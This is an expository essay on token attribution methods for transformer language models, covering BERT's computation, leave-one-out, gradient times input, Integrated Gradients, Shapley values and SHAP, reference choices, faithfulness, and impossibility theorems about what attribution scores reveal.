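# What attribution methods for transformer language models should deliver, and how to tell whether they do

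## What an attribution method is asked to explain

An attribution method scores how much each part of an input contributes to one output of a model. For a language model, the parts are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Software usually displays the scores as a heatmap, with a stronger background colour for tokens with larger scores. Developers use attributions to debug wrong predictions and find biases, according to *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024).

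Nearly all current language models are transformers, a kind of neural network that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) introduced for machine translation. A transformer mixes information from all over a text many times before it produces an output, so it is hard to tell how much any one token contributed.

### One sentence through BERT

BERT is a transformer that Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) at Google trained on books and English Wikipedia, mainly to fill in hidden words. They then fine-tuned it (trained it further on a particular task) with one added output layer. Suppose a developer has fine-tuned BERT to label film reviews as positive or negative, and the input is "The plot is thin but the acting is superb".

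BERT first splits the text into tokens from a vocabulary of 30,000. Common words stay whole and rare ones break into pieces, but we assume that each of the nine words here is one token. BERT then adds two special tokens, which makes eleven positions. [CLS] goes at the start, and the classifier later makes its prediction from that position. [SEP] marks the end of the sentence and separates it from the second one in tasks that have two. Each position gets an embedding, which is a list of 768 numbers in BERT-base, the smaller of the two published sizes. The embedding is the sum of three learned vectors, one for the token, one for the sentence it belongs to and one for its position.

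The embeddings then pass through twelve layers, each with an attention block and a feed-forward block. Attention is the only place where positions exchange information. Each attention block has twelve heads, and each head multiplies the vector at every position by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value vector. To update position $i$, the head compares the query at $i$ with the key at every position $j$, turns the results into weights between 0 and 1 that sum to 1, and adds up the value vectors in those proportions:

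$$a_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right), \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\, v_j$$

Here $d_k$ is the dimension of the query and key vectors, and softmax makes the weights positive and makes them sum to 1. If the weight from [CLS] to "superb" is 0.6, the head's output at [CLS] is 0.6 times the value vector of "superb" plus smaller shares of the other tokens' value vectors. BERT-base has 144 heads, so this short input produces 17,424 attention weights.

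The model joins the outputs of the twelve heads, multiplies them by another learned matrix, and adds the result to the vector that entered the block. This addition is the residual connection. Because of it, a position's earlier content carries on alongside whatever attention brings in. Layer normalization follows: it subtracts the mean of the vector's numbers, divides by their standard deviation, and rescales the result with learned factors. The division makes trouble for attribution, since the standard deviation depends on the whole vector, and so the size of one token's share depends on what the other tokens put there. (BERT normalizes after each block; newer models normalize before it, as Ferrando and colleagues note.)

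The feed-forward block works on each position separately. It expands the vector to 3,072 numbers, applies a non-linear function, and shrinks it back to 768. A second residual connection and a second normalization complete the layer.

After the twelfth layer, the classifier takes only the vector at [CLS] and multiplies it by a matrix with one row per label. This gives each label a raw score, or logit. If the logits are 3.0 for "positive" and −1.2 for "negative", softmax converts them to a probability of about 98.5% for "positive". The [CLS] vector has taken in information from the other positions twelve times, while those positions were also taking in information from one another, and its 768 numbers contain no record of which token they came from.

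In a decoder-only model, such as GPT or Llama, each position can use information only from itself and earlier positions. The output comes from the last position, where a final matrix produces one logit for each token in the vocabulary. The selected token is then added to the input for the next step.

### Scores for one target

An attribution explains a single number, called the target. In the example, the natural target is the "positive" logit. For a decoder-only model, it might be the logit of one next token. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) points out that each gradient method attributes one scalar, such as a class logit or the log-likelihood of a token.

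A heatmap for the "positive" logit might show tokens that support the label in green and tokens that oppose it in red. In this example, with invented numbers, "superb" is deep green (+2.2), "acting" and "but" are pale green (+0.5 and +0.4), "thin" is strong red (−1.3), "plot" is faint red, and the remaining tokens are close to white. If the target changes to the "negative" logit, "thin" should turn green, so a heatmap means little unless its target is stated.

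Some methods report only the size of a score and drop the sign, so they don't show whether a word pushes towards a prediction or away from it. *Behind the [MASK]* (2026), which studies models that detect dementia, averages each word's scores over all its occurrences, both with and without the sign. A word that pushes strongly towards the diagnosis in half of its occurrences and about as strongly away from it in the other half has a large average size but a signed average near zero. Someone who saw only the sizes would mistake that word for a marker of dementia.

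### The families of method

Gradient methods measure how fast the target changes when the embeddings change slightly. Perturbation methods delete, mask or replace tokens and record how the target changes. Attention-based methods build scores from the attention weights, and later versions also use the vectors those weights multiply. Decomposition methods split the output into one share per token by following the model's arithmetic through the layers.

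The boundaries between these families are not strict. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the output into shares and passes them back through the network, is a decomposition by this description, but Ferrando and colleagues list it with the gradient methods because it works by changing the rules for propagating gradients. None of the families has fallen out of use, either. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) compares its method on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, with gradients, raw attention, later attention-based scores and a decomposition.

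Two simple methods recur so often that they need exact definitions. Leave-one-out is the plainest perturbation method. It scores token $i$ by the change in the target $f$ when that token alone goes missing:

$$\mathrm{LOO}_i = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus i})$$

If the "positive" logit is 3.0 for the full sentence and 0.8 without "superb", then "superb" scores 2.2. The formula doesn't define "missing". One can delete the token, replace it with a mask token, or substitute another plausible word, and the scores may differ. Leave-one-out needs no access to the model's internals. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) notes this practical advantage for occlusion, its name for masking or replacing tokens and spans. Leave-one-out requires one run of the model per token, plus one for the full text, which means ten runs for the nine words here and 10,001 for a prompt of 10,000 tokens.

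Gradient times input is the plainest method of the gradient family. It takes the gradient of the target with respect to the token's embedding $x_i$ and forms the dot product with the embedding itself:

$$\mathrm{GI}_i = \nabla_{x_i} f(x) \cdot x_i = \sum_{k=1}^{768} \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{i,k}}\, x_{i,k}$$

The gradient measures how sensitive the target is to a small change in a token's embedding. Multiplying the gradient by the embedding estimates how far the target would fall if the embedding shrank to zero. Gradient times input therefore approximates a form of leave-one-out that replaces the token's embedding with a vector of zeros, and it needs only one forward and one backward pass to score all tokens.

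The approximation is exact when the target is a linear function of the embeddings. Transformers are far from linear, and the approximation can miss a feature's entire effect. For example, the model $f(x) = \min(x, 1)$ has one input. At $x = 2$, setting $x$ to zero lowers the output from 1 to 0, but the gradient is zero, so the score is zero too. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the mathematics behind these methods, describe this as gradient saturation, meaning that a feature can matter a great deal even where the function is flat. More elaborate gradient methods exist largely to fix this problem.

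### Faithfulness and plausibility

The invented heatmap above is persuasive because most people would pick "superb", but that is not evidence that the model relied on the word. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two qualities that earlier work had often conflated. Plausibility is how convincing an interpretation is to people. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its prediction. Either can occur without the other. If the classifier had learned to count commas, a faithful heatmap would highlight commas, and people would find it implausible.

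They worry about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that she takes to be the model's actual reasoning. If that explanation is convincing but false, it may be worse than any other kind.

They also describe a fictional system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users learn to trust the model when the highlights look sensible, and their decisions improve, even though every heatmap is false by construction. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore conclude that neither human ratings nor users' success at a task can establish faithfulness. They also rule out human-made answer keys, because these record what people think the model should have used, and an attribution method must explain the model's wrong predictions too.

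In the second half of their argument, which concerns the standard of proof, they propose grading faithfulness by degree. Researchers tended to treat it as all or nothing, and to refute a method by constructing a case where it fails. But an interpretation is an approximation that discards information, so it will always depart from the model on some inputs, and a determined critic will find one. A test that every method fails can't help anyone choose between methods. With grading, a method might be faithful enough for sentiment in film reviews but not for question answering, or for some regions of the input space but not for others.

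This seems right, but in 2020 it was a proposal without a measure, and they left the formal definition to the field as an open challenge. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) offers a definition. An attribution is faithful relative to a model, a family of interventions (such as masking single tokens) and a tolerance. It must meet two conditions, agreement and validity. Agreement means the scores predict the effects of those interventions to within the tolerance. Validity, for masking, means the model was trained on masked text, so its behaviour on such text is informative.

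Under this definition, an attribution method is faithful only with respect to particular changes to the input. Leave-one-out scores match the effects of deleting single words perfectly, because they are measurements of those effects, but they may poorly predict the effect of deleting two words at once.

The same work faults gradient methods on agreement and perturbation methods on validity. The second criticism is too strong as a general claim, because validity, too, is a matter of degree. Devlin and colleagues selected 15% of tokens for prediction during BERT's pre-training and replaced 80% of those with a mask token, so about 12% of the text that BERT saw was masked. An input with one word in nine masked is close to that rate. But the mask token never appeared during fine-tuning, when the classifier learned its task.

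### What the literature asks for

Faithfulness heads a longer list of requirements, which different authors stress to different extents:

- Faithfulness: the scores reflect what the model computed.
- Completeness: the scores sum to the target's value on the input minus its value on a reference, an input that stands for "information absent".
- Use of the model's own signals: the method takes account of what the transformer passes between positions and layers.
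- Dependence on the target, with sign: the scores change with the output in question and show support and opposition.
- Account of interactions: the method registers effects that tokens have only together.
- Stability: small changes to the input that leave the model's behaviour alone leave the scores nearly alone.
- Sensitivity to the model's weights: a model with different learned numbers, and so different behaviour, gets different scores.
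- Readability: a person can take in the result and draw correct conclusions from it.
- Affordable cost: the method runs on models and texts of the size that people actually use.

Some of these are mathematical properties that can be proved, while others can only be established by experiment. The third is partly a research programme. *Transformer-specific Interpretability*, a conference tutorial by Mohebbi, Jumelet and colleagues (2024), argues that general-purpose methods disagree with one another and behave inconsistently across domains, and that methods built around the transformer's own components are more promising. Some of the organizers had designed such methods. Their argument is a reason to try these methods, but a method can use every internal signal and still combine the signals incorrectly.

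Sarpong and Commey define stability as requiring that the distance between two attributions be at most some constant times the distance between the two inputs. This definition is natural for images, but Jacovi and Goldberg point out that such measures are hard to use on language because words do not come in small increments.

Limited compute restricts what an attribution method can explain. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) objects that perturbation methods need many forward passes. Measuring interactions between tokens takes much more compute, because a text of 1,000 tokens contains 499,500 pairs.

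The requirements can also conflict outright. Suppose a target equals 1 when "not" and "bad" are both present and 0 otherwise. Deleting either word lowers the target by 1, so leave-one-out gives each word a score of 1, for a sum of 2. Completeness, with a reference that lacks both words, requires a sum of 1, so no pair of scores can satisfy completeness and also match the effects of deletion. An even split satisfies completeness by giving each word a score of 1/2, but that is only half the effect of deleting the word.

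Stability can also conflict with faithfulness. If the model reaches the same label by different routes for two nearly identical sentences, giving both sentences similar scores would misrepresent how the model works. Readability conflicts with faithfulness when the model relies on many weak cues, because a heatmap with three bright words is easier to read than a more faithful one with a faint tint on all eleven tokens.

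## Proofs: what axioms guarantee and what they cannot

When a target equals 1 only if "not" and "bad" are both present, an even split gives each word 1/2. Some proofs single out this split from the many possible ones. They start from axioms, which are properties that a method must have for every model and every input. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, turned to axioms because they could think of no empirical test that separated the possible causes of a wrong-looking heatmap. The model may have behaved oddly, the altered inputs in the test may have confused it, or the attribution method may be at fault.

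### Six axioms

Write $f$ for the target, $x$ for the input and $x'$ for the reference. Six axioms recur in this literature:

- Completeness: the scores sum to $f(x) - f(x')$.
- Sensitivity: if $x$ and $x'$ differ in one feature only, and the target differs too, that feature gets a non-zero score.
- Dummy: a feature on which $f$ does not depend gets a score of zero.
- Symmetry: if swapping two features never changes $f$, and the two have equal values in the input and equal values in the reference, they get equal scores.
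- Linearity: the scores for $a f_1 + b f_2$ are $a$ times the scores for $f_1$ plus $b$ times the scores for $f_2$.
- Implementation invariance: two models that give the same output for every input get the same scores.

Completeness implies sensitivity, because if only one feature differs between the input and the baseline, its score must equal the whole difference in output. Gradient times input fails both axioms. For example, it gives $x$ a score of zero on $\min(x, 1)$ when $x > 1$. Linearity lets us compute the heatmap for the "positive" logit minus the "negative" logit by subtracting the "negative" logit's heatmap from the "positive" logit's.

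Leave-one-out satisfies five of the six axioms if it replaces the missing token with the reference. It fails only completeness, because "not" and "bad" get 1 each. Completeness is therefore the only one of these axioms that gives a reason to prefer a more elaborate method. Sundararajan and colleagues defend it as a check that the accounting is comprehensive, and they call it clearly desirable when the output is used as a number, such as an insurance premium. They claim less for models whose output is used only to pick the top label, which include many text classifiers.

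Implementation invariance is the most contestable of the six. DeepLIFT, a method that passes credit backwards through a network, violates it. In place of gradients, DeepLIFT uses ratios of finite changes, measured from the reference. Sundararajan and colleagues compare two small networks built from ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big), \qquad g = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

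The two networks agree on every input. At $x_1 = 3$ and $x_2 = 1$ both output 1, and at the reference (0, 0) both output 0. In $f$, the input to the outer ReLU rises by 2, from −1 to 1, but its output rises by only 1. DeepLIFT therefore halves the contributions of both features, from 3 and −1 to 1.5 and −0.5. In $g$, the inner ReLU reduces the contribution of $x_1$ from 3 to 2, and the contribution of $x_2$ stays at −1.

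Implementation invariance requires an attribution method to give the same scores to any two networks that compute the same outputs for every input. The argument for this axiom is that training can arrive at either network by chance, and the scores should not depend on chance. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) says that without it, scores may carry information about the architecture. But Jacovi and Goldberg define faithfulness in terms of the process by which a model reaches its prediction, and a method that satisfies the axiom cannot show that two transformers compute the same outputs in different ways. That is acceptable to an auditor who cares only about behaviour, but not to a researcher who wants to know how the model works. The axiom is also hard to reconcile with the demand that a method use the transformer's own internal signals.

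### Integrated Gradients

Completeness requires some rule for dividing $f(x) - f(x')$ among the features, and Integrated Gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, takes one from calculus. Move in a straight line from the reference to the input, so that after a fraction $\alpha$ of the way the model receives $x' + \alpha(x - x')$. At each point, the chain rule splits the rate at which the target changes into one term per feature:

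$$\frac{d}{d\alpha} f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big) = \sum_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\,(x_i - x'_i)$$

Now integrate both sides from $\alpha = 0$ to $\alpha = 1$. The left side becomes $f(x) - f(x')$, and each term on the right becomes the score of one feature:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

The scores therefore sum to the right total by construction. For $\min(x, 1)$ with input 2 and reference 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The integral is 1/2, so the score is 2 × 1/2 = 1, the whole effect that gradient times input missed.

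In a language model, the features are the coordinates of the embeddings, and a token's score is the sum of its coordinates' scores. Software replaces the integral with an average of gradients at evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the sum of all scores within 5% of the correct total, $f(x) - f(x')$, although a translation system needed 100 to 1,000. They recommend comparing the two and adding points if they disagree. Sarpong and Commey observe that gradient times input is the version with a single point and a reference of zero.

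A curved path would also give a complete method, but with different scores, so the choice of a straight line needs justifying. In 2004, in work on cost sharing, Friedman proved that only path methods satisfy all of completeness, linearity, dummy and implementation invariance. Sundararajan and colleagues then proved that the straight line is the only path that also satisfies symmetry. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions to Internal Neuron Attributions* (2022) traces the method's theoretical appeal to this argument and to the claim that rival methods fail at least one axiom.

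The uniqueness result holds only among methods that use a single path. Sundararajan and colleagues note that an average over several paths can also satisfy all the axioms, and one such average is the Shapley value, the other main product of this literature. The symmetry axiom also hardly ever applies to features in a real transformer language model, because position vectors mean that swapping two words nearly always changes the output.

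Sundararajan and colleagues claim completeness for any function that is differentiable almost everywhere, but Lerma and Lucas showed in 2021 that this condition is not enough. A counterexample is $f = \min(x_1, x_2)$, with reference (0, 0) and input (1, 1). The function has a kink wherever $x_1 = x_2$, and the whole straight path from reference to input lies along that kink. The partial derivatives don't exist anywhere on the path, so the integral is undefined. The problem doesn't arise for models without kinks.

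### The Shapley value and SHAP

Lloyd Shapley posed a similar problem in 1953 for cooperative games: players earn more together than apart, and they must share the proceeds. Let the tokens be the players, and let $v(S)$ be the target's value when only the tokens in the set $S$ are present, measured from its value when none are. Suppose the tokens arrive one at a time in random order, and each receives the change in $v$ that its arrival causes. The Shapley value of a token is its average receipt over all orders. With $d$ tokens in a set $N$:

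$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d - |S| - 1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

"Not" and "bad" can arrive in two orders. The first to arrive adds nothing and the second adds 1, so each averages 1/2.

Sarpong and Commey sketch the short uniqueness proof. It starts with games whose value is 1 if every token of some set $T$ is present and 0 otherwise. The dummy axiom gives tokens outside $T$ a score of zero, symmetry gives tokens inside $T$ equal scores, and completeness makes the scores sum to 1, so each token in $T$ gets $1/|T|$. Every value function is a weighted sum of such games, so by linearity its scores are the same weighted sum of the scores in those games.

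For each token, the Shapley value gives equal total weight to every possible number of other tokens present. In a nine-word sentence, the effect of adding "superb" to an empty text therefore has a weight of 1/9, as does the effect of adding it to the other eight words. Sets of one to seven other words share the remaining 7/9. Leave-one-out uses only the effect of adding the word to the other eight, whereas the Shapley value depends heavily on fragments unlike anything in a film-review classifier's training data.

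Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, brought this theory to the methods then in use. They noticed that six of them, including LIME, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, all explain a prediction with the same kind of formula:

$$g(z) = \phi_0 + \sum_i \phi_i z_i$$

Here $z_i$ is 1 if feature $i$ is present and 0 if it is absent. LIME chooses the $\phi_i$ by fitting such a formula to the model's outputs on altered inputs. Lundberg and Lee proved that only the Shapley values satisfy local accuracy, missingness and consistency. Local accuracy means that the formula reproduces the model's output on the actual input. Missingness means that absent features score zero. Consistency means that if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination with other features, its score does not fall. LIME's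 usual settings don't produce the Shapley values, so the resulting scores violate local accuracy or consistency.

SHAP applies the Shapley formula to a particular value function $v$, which gives the model's expected output given the features in a subset $S$. Implementations usually approximate this expectation. One approximation assumes that the features are independent. Also assuming that the model is linear amounts to replacing each absent feature with its average. Exact computation also becomes impractical as the number of feature combinations grows. Nine words have 512 combinations, and Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit at about 20 features.

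Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP therefore samples combinations and fits the formula by weighted regression. With nine words as features, the regression gives a combination that keeps one word 35 times the weight of one that keeps four. The weights are symmetric, so a combination that drops one word counts as much as one that keeps only one.

### One product, two references

Sarpong and Commey use the smallest model with an interaction, $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$, to show how two methods can disagree without either being wrong. At the input (1, 1), the output is 1 and the gradient is $(x_2, x_1) = (1, 1)$, so gradient times input gives each feature a score of 1.

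For Integrated Gradients with reference (0, 0), the path runs through the points $(\alpha, \alpha)$. The derivative with respect to $x_1$ there is $\alpha$, and its integral from 0 to 1 is 1/2, which is the attribution to $x_1$. With reference (1, 0), $x_1$ stays fixed along the path, so its attribution is 0. The derivative with respect to $x_2$ is 1 along the whole path, so the attribution to $x_2$ is 1.

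| Method | Reference | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ | Sum | $f(x) - f(x')$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | (0, 0), implicitly | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Integrated Gradients | (0, 0) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value | (0, 0) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| Integrated Gradients | (1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value | (1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If $x_1$ stands for "not" and $x_2$ for "bad", the reference (1, 0) is a text that already contains "not", so "bad" gets all the credit for completing the phrase. Changing the reference can also change the sign of the attributions. With reference (2, 2), where the output is 4, Integrated Gradients gives each feature −3/2, even though the model and the input are the same.

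Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value both satisfy all six axioms and agree in this table, but they can give different scores. Sundararajan and colleagues take $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with reference (0, 0) and input (1, 3). Along the straight path $x_1$ is always the smaller, so Integrated Gradients gives it the full score of 1. The Shapley value uses only the combinations in which each feature is fully present or fully absent. The output is 0 when only one feature is present, so the Shapley value gives each feature 1/2. Sundararajan and colleagues argue for one method from axioms, but they concede that preferring one of these answers is "somewhat subjective".

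### What can stand for an absent word

The axioms assume that a reference input has already been chosen. For images, Sundararajan and colleagues use a black image. For text, they recommend a vector of zeros for each word's embedding. They reason that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, so a zero embedding represents a word with no importance. They acknowledge that no valid text has such embeddings. With this reference, the scores for their question classifier identified "how many" as a sign of a numeric answer and, more oddly, the name "charles" as a sign of a yes/no question. These findings look useful, but their text models were a convolutional network and a recurrent network, not transformers.

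Layer normalization in transformers removes differences of scale, so a vector and half of that vector give practically the same result. If a model normalizes the whole embedding before its first layer, shrinking the embedding towards zero barely changes the output until the embedding is very close to zero, and evenly spaced points along the path will miss that change. Shrinking only the word's part of the embedding and leaving the position's part alone avoids this, but the reference is then no longer a vector of zeros.

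A padding token is another possible reference. Software appends these tokens to short texts so that all texts in a batch have the same length, and it normally makes the model ignore them, so their embedding gets little or no training. If the model has to read the padding token for an attribution, the embedding's effect is unknown. If the model still ignores it, using it as the reference amounts to deleting the word.

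BERT is trained with its [MASK] token, but as a prompt to guess the missing word rather than as a sign that no word is there. In "The plot is thin but the acting is [MASK]", the word "but" suggests something favourable, and BERT may well represent the gap as a favourable word. The score of "superb" then measures what the word adds to that guess. If the model can fully predict "superb" from the context, the score could be near zero, even though the word expresses the reviewer's verdict. Even a sentence made only of masks contains information about the length of the review. Decoder-only models usually have no mask token.

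Sundararajan and colleagues advise developers to choose a reference whose score is near zero, so that the attributions divide up the output itself. This works for probabilities, but zero has no special meaning for a logit, because adding 5 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. They also warn that a low score isn't enough, since someone could alter an image of a microscope imperceptibly until its "elephant" score is zero, and the attributions would then partly reflect the alteration.

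In the invented heatmap for the film review, the scores sum to a little under 1.8, while the "positive" logit is 3.0. If completeness holds, the reference has a "positive" logit of slightly more than 1.2. The heatmap doesn't show this part of the output, which isn't attributed to any token.

Averaging over many references, such as examples from the training data, avoids dependence on a single unusual one. This is awkward with text, because the eighth word of another review may be "the" or may not exist. The result also depends on which references are averaged. If they are mostly enthusiastic reviews, a lukewarm word counts as negative.

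### Five choices behind a score

Sarpong and Commey argue that no attribution method is free of assumptions. They trace the assumptions to five choices, which users rarely see.

| Choice | What it settles | Examples of methods it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Value function | The target's value when some features are absent | SHAP, Kernel SHAP |
| Reference | The input with which the actual one is compared | Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT |
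| Path | The route from the reference to the input | Integrated Gradients and its variants |
| Perturbation distribution | The altered inputs that count as nearby | LIME, masking of tokens |
| Conservation rule | The quantity that passes back through the layers | Layer-wise relevance propagation, DeepLIFT |

An axiom may not guarantee what it seems to, depending on the value function. Suppose a model outputs $x_1$ and ignores $x_2$, but in the data the two features are always equal, and are 0 or 1 with equal probability. SHAP, as Lundberg and Lee define it, assigns each set of features the model's expected output given their values. At the input (1, 1), the expected output is 1/2 with no feature known and 1 with either one known, because $x_2$ reveals $x_1$. Each feature therefore gets 1/4, even though the model ignores $x_2$. The dummy axiom still holds for the value function, because $x_2$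 raises the expected output, but it fails for the model, which is what a developer cares about.

If one instead fills in absent features independently of those present, $x_1$ gets 1/2 and $x_2$ gets 0, but the model must then process combinations that never occur, such as (1, 0). Sarpong and Commey report that Janzing and colleagues recommend independent filling for almost all purposes, while Aas and colleagues prefer the conditional version for risk management because it keeps to realistic inputs. The choice matters for text because words depend strongly on one another, so that "San", for example, is easy to guess from "Francisco".

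Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for papers that use attributions, so that researchers report their assumptions along with the heatmap. The checklist covers the five choices, and two of its items deal with how researchers evaluated the attributions. Sarpong and Commey also want papers that use Shapley values to name the version they computed, since at least four are in use and can disagree on simple examples. They regard dependence on the reference as correct behaviour, and fault researchers only for leaving the reference unstated or presenting the resulting scores as canonical. This seems right but incomplete, because disclosure lets a second researcher reproduce a heatmap but doesn't show whether the chosen reference suited the question.

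### What a complete score fails to reveal

Axioms constrain attribution scores, but they don't establish what a user can infer from them. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies what a feature's score lets a user infer about how the model behaves near the input. For example, a loan applicant may want to know whether a higher credit score would help, or a hospital may want to know whether a model that reads X-rays reacts to a watermark.

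One feature is enough to show the difficulty. Compare two models:

$$f_A(x) = x, \qquad f_B(x) = 3x - 2x^2$$

Let the reference be 0 and the input 1. Both models output 0 at the reference and 1 at the input, so every complete method gives the feature a score of 1 in both. But the slope at the input is +1 for the first model and 3 − 4 = −1 for the second, so a small increase in the feature raises the first model's output and lowers the second's. The user cannot tell from the scores which model is which.

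The theorem generalizes this example to methods that are complete and linear. Completeness is defined as above, except that the reference may be a whole distribution of inputs. Linearity here means that if a model has no interactions, so that $f(x) = \sum_j f_j(x_j)$, the method gives feature $j$ the same score as it would in $f_j$ alone. The version of SHAP that fills in features independently satisfies both conditions, and so does Integrated Gradients if the model is smooth enough.

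The proof requires that the features vary continuously around the input and that at least part of the reference distribution lie outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. The class of possible models must also be rich enough to include models that behave in either of the ways being compared near the input and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Ordinary ReLU networks of reasonable size meet this last condition.

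Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user's inference as a statistical test between two hypotheses, say that the output rises with the feature near the input or that it falls. The test takes the score and returns a probability of rejecting the first hypothesis. Its specificity is the probability of correctly keeping the first hypothesis, and its sensitivity (unrelated to the axiom of that name) is the probability of correctly rejecting it. Each is a worst case over all models that fit the hypothesis in question. For any test based on a complete and linear method,

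$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

No test based on attribution scores has a better worst case than guessing, whether by flipping a coin (specificity 0.5, sensitivity 0.5) or by always rejecting the null hypothesis (specificity 0, sensitivity 1).

The proof constructs the confusing models explicitly. For any behaviour near the input and any score, one can fix the model's output in that neighbourhood and bend the function outside it until the output at the input minus the average output on the references equals the score. Doing this for one model that rises near the input and one that falls, with the same score for both, gives two models that no test based on the score can tell apart. A complete method has to account for the bending, even though it happens far from the region of interest, because the references lie there. The plain gradient doesn't depend on the references,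 and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for small enough neighbourhoods it determines without error whether the output is sensitive to a feature.

The theorem concerns what users can learn from methods that satisfy both completeness and linearity. It does not show that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable desiderata, as Sarpong and Commey summarize it, and Integrated Gradients satisfies both properties. The theorem does not apply to methods that give up one of the two, and a recent one, Matryoshka Attribution, is claimed to escape it.

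We may learn little about trained models from a worst case over all models in a rich class. One of Bilodeau and colleagues' two replies to this objection is an average-case result for models of the form $f(x) = a x^n - x$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. The sign of the score disagrees with the slope at $x = 1$ in a quarter to a half of cases. But this figure depends on their assumption that the references average zero. With $n = 2$ and a single reference at 0.8, the signs disagree in only about 2% of cases.

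The other reply is an experiment, and it is more convincing. It used ten networks trained on each of five tabular and three image datasets, with 20 test examples scored per network. The correct answers came from moving a feature up and down by as much as a tenth of its range and recording the output. SHAP and Integrated Gradients came close to random guessing in almost all cases, both at identifying which direction of change in a feature raised the output and at finding the features that mattered locally. Gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular data, but on images every method was about as good as chance. None of the datasets contained text.

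### From curves to tokens

The theorem assumes continuous features, which matters a lot for language models because people usually want to know what happens when a word is removed or replaced. One can apply the theorem to the coordinates of an embedding, but few people want to know what happens if coordinate 412 of "superb" increases slightly.

Replacing one token with another is the easier case. Bilodeau and colleagues remark that their proof would work for discrete features with more than a few possible values, and BERT's vocabulary is large enough to qualify. Suppose the score of "superb" compares it with [MASK]. The model's outputs for those two tokens don't constrain its output for "decent", so a user can't infer from the score how substituting "decent" would change the output.

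Removal is different because a token is either present or absent, with no values in between where the function could bend. If the target is a sum of separate token effects, a complete and linear score exactly equals the effect of removing the token. The theorem does not apply to such models, because it assumes that the reference lies outside the region of interest, and a user who asks about removal is asking about the reference itself.

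Interactions between tokens also make attributions hard to interpret. Consider an input with two tokens, a reference in which both are absent, and three models. The first outputs $x_1 x_2$, so it needs both tokens. The second outputs their average. The third outputs $x_1 + x_2 - x_1 x_2$, so either token is enough, as when a review contains both "superb" and "excellent". Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value give each token 1/2 in all three models, but removing one token lowers the output by 1, 1/2 and 0 respectively. A user who sees a score of 1/2 therefore learns very little about whether the prediction depends on that word. This is an example of the limits of any method that gives each token a single score.

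Bilodeau and colleagues recommend that users define the task precisely and then query the model directly. They prove that this works for the watermark problem, as long as the model's output can't change too steeply. The test samples altered inputs at random and reports a dependence if the output changes by more than a set threshold. Suppose the threshold is 1% and the feature may vary by 5%. By their formula, five samples are enough to detect a dependence on one feature with probability above 90%. Ten features varied jointly require roughly 20,000 evaluations, because the number needed grows exponentially with the number of features.

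For tokens, the remedy often takes less work. If someone wants to know whether the label depends on "superb", they can run the model once more without the word, though the result applies only to the form of removal they chose. If they want to know whether a hiring model reacts to gendered pronouns, they can swap "he" and "she" in a thousand applications and count how many decisions change. Both tests measure the model's behaviour directly, without a theory of how to assign credit.

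The drawback is that the user must know what to ask. Many developers turn to a heatmap because they don't, and nobody would have thought to test whether "charles" triggers a yes/no answer. Bilodeau and colleagues' framework doesn't cover using scores only to suggest queries worth running. Scores that are no better than guessing in the worst case could still help with this, but only experiments can show whether they do.

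### Rankings that change with retraining

More recently, *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proved that no ranking of collinear features can be at once faithful to the model, stable across retraining with different random seeds, and complete. Collinear features rise and fall together, as income and debt-to-income ratio do in lending data. "Complete" here means that the ranking orders every feature without ties, and has nothing to do with sums. The four-line proof uses the fact that when two features carry nearly the same information, some equally good models will rely more on one and some on the other, so a faithful ranking has to change with the model.

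In this preprint, dated 22 May 2026, independent researchers report using Lean, a program that verifies each logical step of a proof, to check 305 theorems and lemmas. Such checking guarantees that the conclusions follow from the axioms, but not that the axioms describe real training. One axiom, which ties a feature's importance to how often the model uses it, holds only approximately outside an idealized case. The core result doesn't need that axiom, but the quantitative bounds depend on assumptions of this kind. The preprint also wrongly credits Bilodeau and colleagues with proving that completeness and linearity cannot coexist.

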